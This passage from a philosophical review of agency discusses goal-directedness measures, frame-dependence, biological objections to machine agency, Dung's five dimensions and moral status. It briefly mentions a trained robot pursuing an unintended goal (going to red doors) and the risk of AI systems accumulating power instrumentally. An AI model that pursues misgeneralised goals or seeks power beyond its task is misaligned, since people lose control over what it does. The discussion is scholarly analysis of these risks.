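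$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because the score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

We can apply this measure to the ten-state system by treating each tick as a choice between keeping the current state and redrawing it, where the goal is to be in the good state on the next tick. The system scores about 0.25 per tick, while a system that redraws at the same rate in every state scores zero, whatever that rate is. The measure therefore detects steering, which supports van Hateren's claim that the loop does more than add noise.

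But nearly all of the score comes from staying in the good state. The random redraws in the other states, where van Hateren locates agency, add nothing. The score would be the same if the slow state were the worst of the ten and we treated it as the goal. A walker with steered variability would score zero if we instead measured whether it steps left or right, because both directions are always equally likely.

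MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where a system tried to reach one corner without falling off a cliff. The system's score fell towards zero as they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%. When they made the target larger, even a perfect player scored lower for that goal, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

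The choice of outcome matters even more for a language model. Any system that follows a fixed rule seems perfectly directed at producing its own outputs, so scoring a model on the text it writes would be pointless. A better outcome to measure would be whether a program it writes works. If researchers overlook the outcome a system is directed at, its score will be misleadingly low.

#### Whether the answer depends on the observer

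*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every judgement about agency depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices about how to describe the system. The paper divides Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four by treating having a goal and adapting to pursue it as separate conditions. It argues that someone has to decide in advance what satisfies each one.

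A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, so an observer needs some principle for ruling out trivial goals. One observer may also count every change in a system's output as adaptation, while another sees a fixed rule responding to different inputs, as with the language model that learns about the altered command.

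The boundary between a system and its surroundings matters most for steered variability. Abel and colleagues mention that the boundary of a learning program could include its random number generator or leave it out. If the generator is inside, the program produces its own variation; otherwise, the program only adjusts how strongly it responds to something in its surroundings. The same question applies to the code that calculates reward, which may run on the same computer as the learner without being part of it.

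Experiments are still useful if agency depends on a frame of reference, as Abel and colleagues argue. Speed also depends on a frame, but people who agree on the frame can measure it and get the same answer. If changing a stored number changes how much a program varies, it does so wherever we draw the boundary between the program and its surroundings. The frame determines whether we call that number the program's own estimate. Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention is to prefer the frame that gives the best predictions.

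### Whether machines can be agents at all

Some biologists and philosophers think no program of the present kind could be an agent, whatever such tests showed. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) gives three reasons. First, organisms make and maintain themselves, so the goal of staying alive is their own, whereas a program's goals always come from outside. Second, the enzymes that read a cell's genes are products of those genes, but software does not build the computer it runs on. Third, organisms have to work out what matters in a world nobody has defined for them, while a program's world consists of code and data that already have a definite form.

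Jaeger infers from the third reason that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or badly defined problems. This has not held up, since language-model agents now take vague requests, work out what is relevant and break the task into definite steps. Jaeger could reply that nothing is relevant to the agent itself because it has no life to maintain, but that reply relies on the first reason.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, ask whether a machine or its creator would judge if the machine's action had succeeded. They conclude that any apparent agency in a machine belongs to the people who made it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because they operate within pre-programmed objectives.

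It isn't always clear whose goal a trained system has. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a charger that is always beside a red door. The robot may learn to go to red doors, and still do so after the engineers move the charger. Nobody wanted it to have this goal, so it is odd to say the robot borrowed the goal from the engineers. But going to red doors doesn't benefit the robot either, so a goal that isn't the engineers' need not serve the robot.

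Soto and Sonnenschein also require an agent to anticipate outcomes while choosing among options. They regard all cells as agents, but a cell whose only response was steered variability would not meet this condition. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by a similar ability, the ability to model what would follow from different possible actions. This definition explicitly allows for artificial agents. A machine that plans would count as an agent under it, but a bacterium that only varies at random would not.

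Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but systems trained by supervised learning, which teaches a system to match given examples, are not. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an action has because of what it leads to. For example, a game-playing program can learn to give up a piece because doing so helps it win later. Watson requires this kind of detour of a goal-directed system.

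Dung grades systems on five dimensions rather than drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. None of the dimensions requires a system to be made of living matter, and Dung thinks it implausible to deny agency to an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human. The table applies the dimensions to a bacterium with steered variability and to a language-model agent that can use tools.

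| Dimension | What it measures | Bacterium | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations | Minimal | Yes |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity, and learning | Starts by itself but learns little | Has learned a lot, but usually needs an instruction to start |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | Yes | Yes, mostly through computers |
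| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | No | Yes |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on its reasons | No | Disputed |

Dung considers a robot that chooses its movements entirely at random. It starts its own activity and affects its surroundings, but it is not an agent because these abilities serve no goal. A steered system avoids this objection only because its fitness estimate makes some states last longer than others.

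The table also shows why foresight and a stake in the outcome need separate evidence. A language-model agent can compare options before taking one but may have nothing to lose, while a bacterium can lose its life but can't compare one change with another. Finding long-range planning in a machine is therefore weak evidence about whether it has any interest in the result.

A machine doesn't need a stake to be dangerous. Van Hateren warns about machines that reproduce, but Dung points out that a system might accumulate power as a means to almost any goal. Accumulating power would be easier for a system that could plan far ahead and act without human help, whether or not the goal was in any deeper sense its own.

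### Consciousness and moral status

Evidence that a machine is an agent would not show that it is conscious. Dung deliberately defines agency without reference to experience, and leaves open whether a system could score highly on every dimension and still feel nothing. Jaeger treats agency as necessary for consciousness, and concludes that algorithms cannot be conscious because they lack agency. In van Hateren's theory, consciousness results when communication changes the form of an organism's fitness estimate, so a solitary program with steered variability would not be conscious.

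A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake. According to the dominant view, moral status depends on *sentience*. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, and considers it arguably sufficient for moral status and possibly necessary.

Butlin examines the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. A low fitness estimate makes an organism more likely to leave its present state, which may resemble representing that state as bad. The number that controls exploration in a reinforcement learner has the same effect, yet few people would say that the learner suffers when its average reward falls. Butlin therefore asks what features a state must have to represent something as good or bad, and treats whether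 the system is conscious as a separate question.

Some philosophers think a form of agency could be enough for moral status even without consciousness. Dung does not endorse this view but considers which form of agency it would require. A system that seeks or avoids nothing has no interests based on agency, so some goal-directedness is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because a system can pursue a goal that does not matter to it in any morally relevant sense. Planning adds interests in the more distant future, which might give a system a stronger claim not to be destroyed, but only if its interests already count morally.

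The most promising evidence would be the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them, since a being that does this comes to care about them. A bacterium with steered variability cannot do this. A language model can write that it endorses its goals, but it has learned from people who write such things, so researchers would also need to find out whether the reflection affects which goals it pursues.
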